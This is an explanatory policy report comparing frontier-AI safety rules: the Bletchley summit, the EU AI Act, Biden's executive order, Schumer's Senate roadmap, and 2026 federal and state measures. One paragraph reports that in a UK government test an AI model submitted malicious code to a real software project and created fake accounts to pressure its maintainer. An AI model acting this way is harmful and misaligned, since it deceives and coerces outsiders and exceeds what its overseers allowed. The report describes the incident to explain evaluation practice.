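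In 2026 members of both parties began drafting federal rules much stricter than anything in the roadmap. On 4 June Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, companies would have to report on safety risks and incidents, and government-licensed organisations would audit the development of the largest models. The federal rules would replace state ones.

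GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) compares this draft with the AI Act and finds them strikingly similar. Both define which systems the rules cover and who is responsible for them, require a safety check before release and make companies report serious incidents. The American draft is stricter in one way, because an independent body would do the check, whereas the EU often lets manufacturers declare that their own products comply. The comparison is inexact, since the draft covers frontier models and the EU's self-declarations are for high-risk systems. Still, the draft is a surprising proposal from Obernolte, who complained in 2023 about European permission slips.

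In September Cruz was working on a Senate bill with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Schumer was not one of the three senators leading the talks.

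Democrats won the Senate in November, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had called in September for a Senate select committee devoted to AI. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado sent a letter asking Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to consider the idea. He wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that the next leader should have a plan for regulation on the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

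Van Hollen proposed a joint congressional committee on AI, independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, and liability for the harm their products cause. The committee would address the problem that had led Schumer to form his own group in 2023: nearly every committee has some jurisdiction over AI, but none has overall responsibility for it. Van Hollen had already told reporters that "The Senate moves like a glacier", and *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) presents this remark as part of his case for new leadership.

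Schumer's spokesperson told Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January. The spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on risks to national security, workers and consumers that would keep America "at the forefront of innovation", but took no position on a select or joint committee. On 23 November, Giella cited a tally by The 29th Vote in which 16 senators publicly supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen, while most had not declared a preference.

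## What each approach asked of frontier-model developers

In 2023, governments had barely begun to decide what to require of the few companies that train the most capable models. The Bletchley summit produced a plan for voluntary tests, while the EU AI Act required testing and risk reduction by law. Biden's executive order required reports, and Schumer's group left Senate committees to decide what developers should have to do.

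### Voluntary testing at Bletchley

Governments agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) on the summit's first day. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems that could cause harm. It identifies the main dangers as deliberate misuse of such models and models acting against human intentions. Governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed that there was potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

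The Bletchley Declaration made few demands of developers. It said that those building unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each government could write rules to suit its own laws, which helps explain why the United States, the EU and China all agreed to it.

A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. China, Alibaba and Tencent all sent people to the summit but are not on the list.

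Under this plan, developers would keep designing and running their own safety tests. Governments would make sure outsiders also evaluated the models, before and after release, for risks to national security, public safety and society. Governments would share the results, when safe, with other countries where the model would be available. Sunak said governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

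The UK government described the plan as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone. That was true in principle, but the statement gave no government the right to see a model and set no deadline for handing one over. It also attached no consequence to a bad result, so a company could still release a model that did badly.

Britain's AI Safety Institute was to do much of the practical work, starting with preparing a process to evaluate the models that companies would release in 2024. The American institute would implement the voluntary risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the two institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes. They gave governments staff who could examine models, and any compulsory testing would also need such staff.

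Britain did not rush to make testing compulsory. Its AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament, and Sunak argued that governments first had to understand what the models could do. Schumer gave a similar reason for not rushing into rules. The British government had instead encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, a minister told Parliament a week after it ended.

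### American rivalry and Schumer's silence

Several commentators thought the Biden administration had upstaged its hosts. "The US definitely cut across the summit," Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). A week before the summit, Sunak had promised the world's first AI safety institute, and the Americans used the event to announce their own. Harris gave her main speech at a different location, where it would get more press attention. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told the summit that countries had to cooperate but "we will compete as nations".

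Officials on both sides denied any quarrel. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had shared its plans for an institute months earlier and that the two governments had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sunak publicly welcomed the announcement. Nover reported that Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group credited the British with "a great event" but thought the White House had produced the more detailed policy. The evidence fits allies competing for attention, as they ordinarily do, better than a dispute over how to test models.

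Schumer appears to have made no public statement about Bletchley. He did not mention the summit in his opening or closing statement at the forum on catastrophic risk five weeks later, and the Senate roadmap does not mention it. His silence does not show whether he approved of it. The roadmap does ask committees to ensure that agencies can negotiate AI agreements with allies, and to develop legislation for joining international AI research institutes. Both requests are compatible with the Bletchley plan, but they would also suit many other partnerships.

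### Legal duties in the EU

The AI Act regulates frontier models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is almost the same as the Bletchley definition. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also uses training compute. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if training it took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

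A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it considers the model equally capable.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to:

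- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Under the EU AI Act, developers do most of the testing themselves, so Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework applies there too, but the Commission can check the results. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct problems, and have the model taken off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

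The EU AI Act's duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to meet its three chapters by other means. In its first requests for information, the office asked extra questions of providers whose models pose systemic risk.

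The Commission's ability to use these powers well is less certain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament with Tudorache, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. Companies already had to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it no longer depends entirely on what companies choose to report.

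### Schumer's forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Schumer's first published outline was stricter about testing than anything his group later proposed. Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from April 2023, says his framework would require companies to let independent experts review and test AI technologies before a public release or update, and would give users access to the results. The outline did not limit the requirement to frontier models or specify who would choose the experts. It would have gone further than the AI Act by requiring outside testing before release.

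When the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies that summer, Schumer praised the commitments and said that legislation should "build and expand" on them (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*). He took up the most serious risks at the eighth Insight Forum on 6 December, where participants spent the first hour on long-term dangers and the second on possible solutions.

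In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen. He also asked whether other countries would follow if the United States limited artificial general intelligence, which he described as a potential "digital god". He called AI less dangerous than nuclear power in most of its uses, but not as harmless as electricity. He said the forum's purpose was to consider "what guardrails, if any" the country needed against long-term harm.

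Schumer then asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AGI being disastrous for humanity. People in the room told Axios that answers were "all over the place" and that some guests would not give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*). Schumer did not give his own number. He told reporters that some participants had been less alarmed than he expected.

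Schumer's language was firmer by the end of the forum. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against a race to the bottom, covering both immediate and long-term risks. He also wanted the federal government to ensure that research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, happened quickly and in the United States. He did not say what the guardrails should be. Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, because committees might be less willing to take up ideas that other senators had already claimed.

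Rounds was also not worried about being slower than the EU, which was about to finish its law. He said that if Europeans regulated AI, "they will chase AI development to the United States." Schumer did not make this prediction in his statements at the forum.

### The roadmap on long-term risk

The roadmap, released five months later, contained no proposal for Schumer's enforceable guardrails. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". It did not say which standards, or who should decide whether a system met them. On compulsory testing, it asked committees for a framework that would specify "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". In April 2023, Schumer had called for such a requirement for every release.

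The roadmap is more thoughtful about which models to cover. The senators had heard proposals to sort AI systems by training compute, size or use, and preferred to sort them by capability. Committees would look for "proxy metrics" only where tests could not measure capabilities directly, and would update the rules as research improved. This is sensible, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute, so a new model below a fixed compute threshold can match an older one above it. The advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. The AI Act uses both compute and capability.

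On national security, the group asked committees to work out when the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when a system would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands that it should be classified, much as the Department of Energy treats nuclear weapons information. Classification would burden a developer far more than filing an EU safety report. The senators also wanted committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

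### Two models compared

Biden's order also set its threshold by training compute. Its reporting duty applied above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's number, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of their safety tests, but the order did not require models to pass those tests.

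Brent Skorup of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian-leaning research centre, told Nover that many modest-sized and open-source companies would face scrutiny they had not expected. The main threshold, 10^26 operations, weakens that objection because few modest-sized companies could afford to reach it in 2023.

If a company trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^25 operations and offers it in both Europe and the United States, its training compute is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of Biden's. A model trained with 2×10^26 operations exceeds both.

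| | 3×10^25 operations | 2×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk, so the developer has to test it, reduce risks, report incidents and secure it | The same duties |
| Executive Order 14110 | No report | Report on training plans, security and test results |
| Bletchley arrangements | Governments may test it if the developer agrees | The same |
| Senate AI roadmap | No duty | No duty |

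The example compares the rules as designed, because they were never all in force at the same time. Trump revoked the order more than six months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

Building the larger model would have changed the developer's obligations only under Biden's order. The order would then mainly have given the government information, while the EU requires the developer of either model to act on the risks it finds. Where the roadmap set no duties, Congress could have created them by writing the capability-based rules that the senators suggested. Those rules might have covered both models or neither, depending on what the models could do.

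### Frontier testing in 2026

Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, still tests frontier models. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access on. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. The episode shows that government testers can do more than read a company's own results, which was much of the point of the Bletchley plan, but also that their tests can put outsiders at risk.

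The American institute has changed more. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

In August 2026, the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It covers the models' cybersecurity risk, according to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the White House had still not published it in early October, when two Democratic senators asked how much influence industry had had on it.

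The administration has also shown that it can restrict access to frontier models without a law on them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees in the United States. It cited an undisclosed national security concern. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), a group of Democratic senators that did not include Schumer criticised the lack of transparency. The roadmap had called for a framework for deciding in advance when such restrictions were justified.

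States have meanwhile imposed the kind of duties that the roadmap only discussed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order, so it would cover the larger model in the example but not the smaller one. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

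An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 goes furthest in checking what developers do. From 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's maximum fine is small compared with 3 per cent of a large company's turnover, but the Illinois audits address a weakness in the AI Act, which leaves much of the testing to the developer.

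Congress could still override these laws. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Schumer and Thune asking for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also urged them to let states go beyond the federal rules.

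Schumer made a narrower request that month, asking for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tested frontier models before deployment and assessed severe risks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He also wanted to know how the administration was keeping advanced chips from China and defending hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. He had already written to the Department of Homeland Security in May about hacking with frontier models, MeriTalk reported.

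Schumer said innovation needed "serious guardrails that earn the trust of the American public", and that Congress might have to act if the administration did not. His announcement contained no legislative proposal. It was a reasonable first step, since senators could not judge a testing framework they had not seen, but a classified briefing would not inform the public. In November, Senator Hickenlooper publicly asked the next majority leader to support "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem", which is close to what Schumer had proposed in April 2023.
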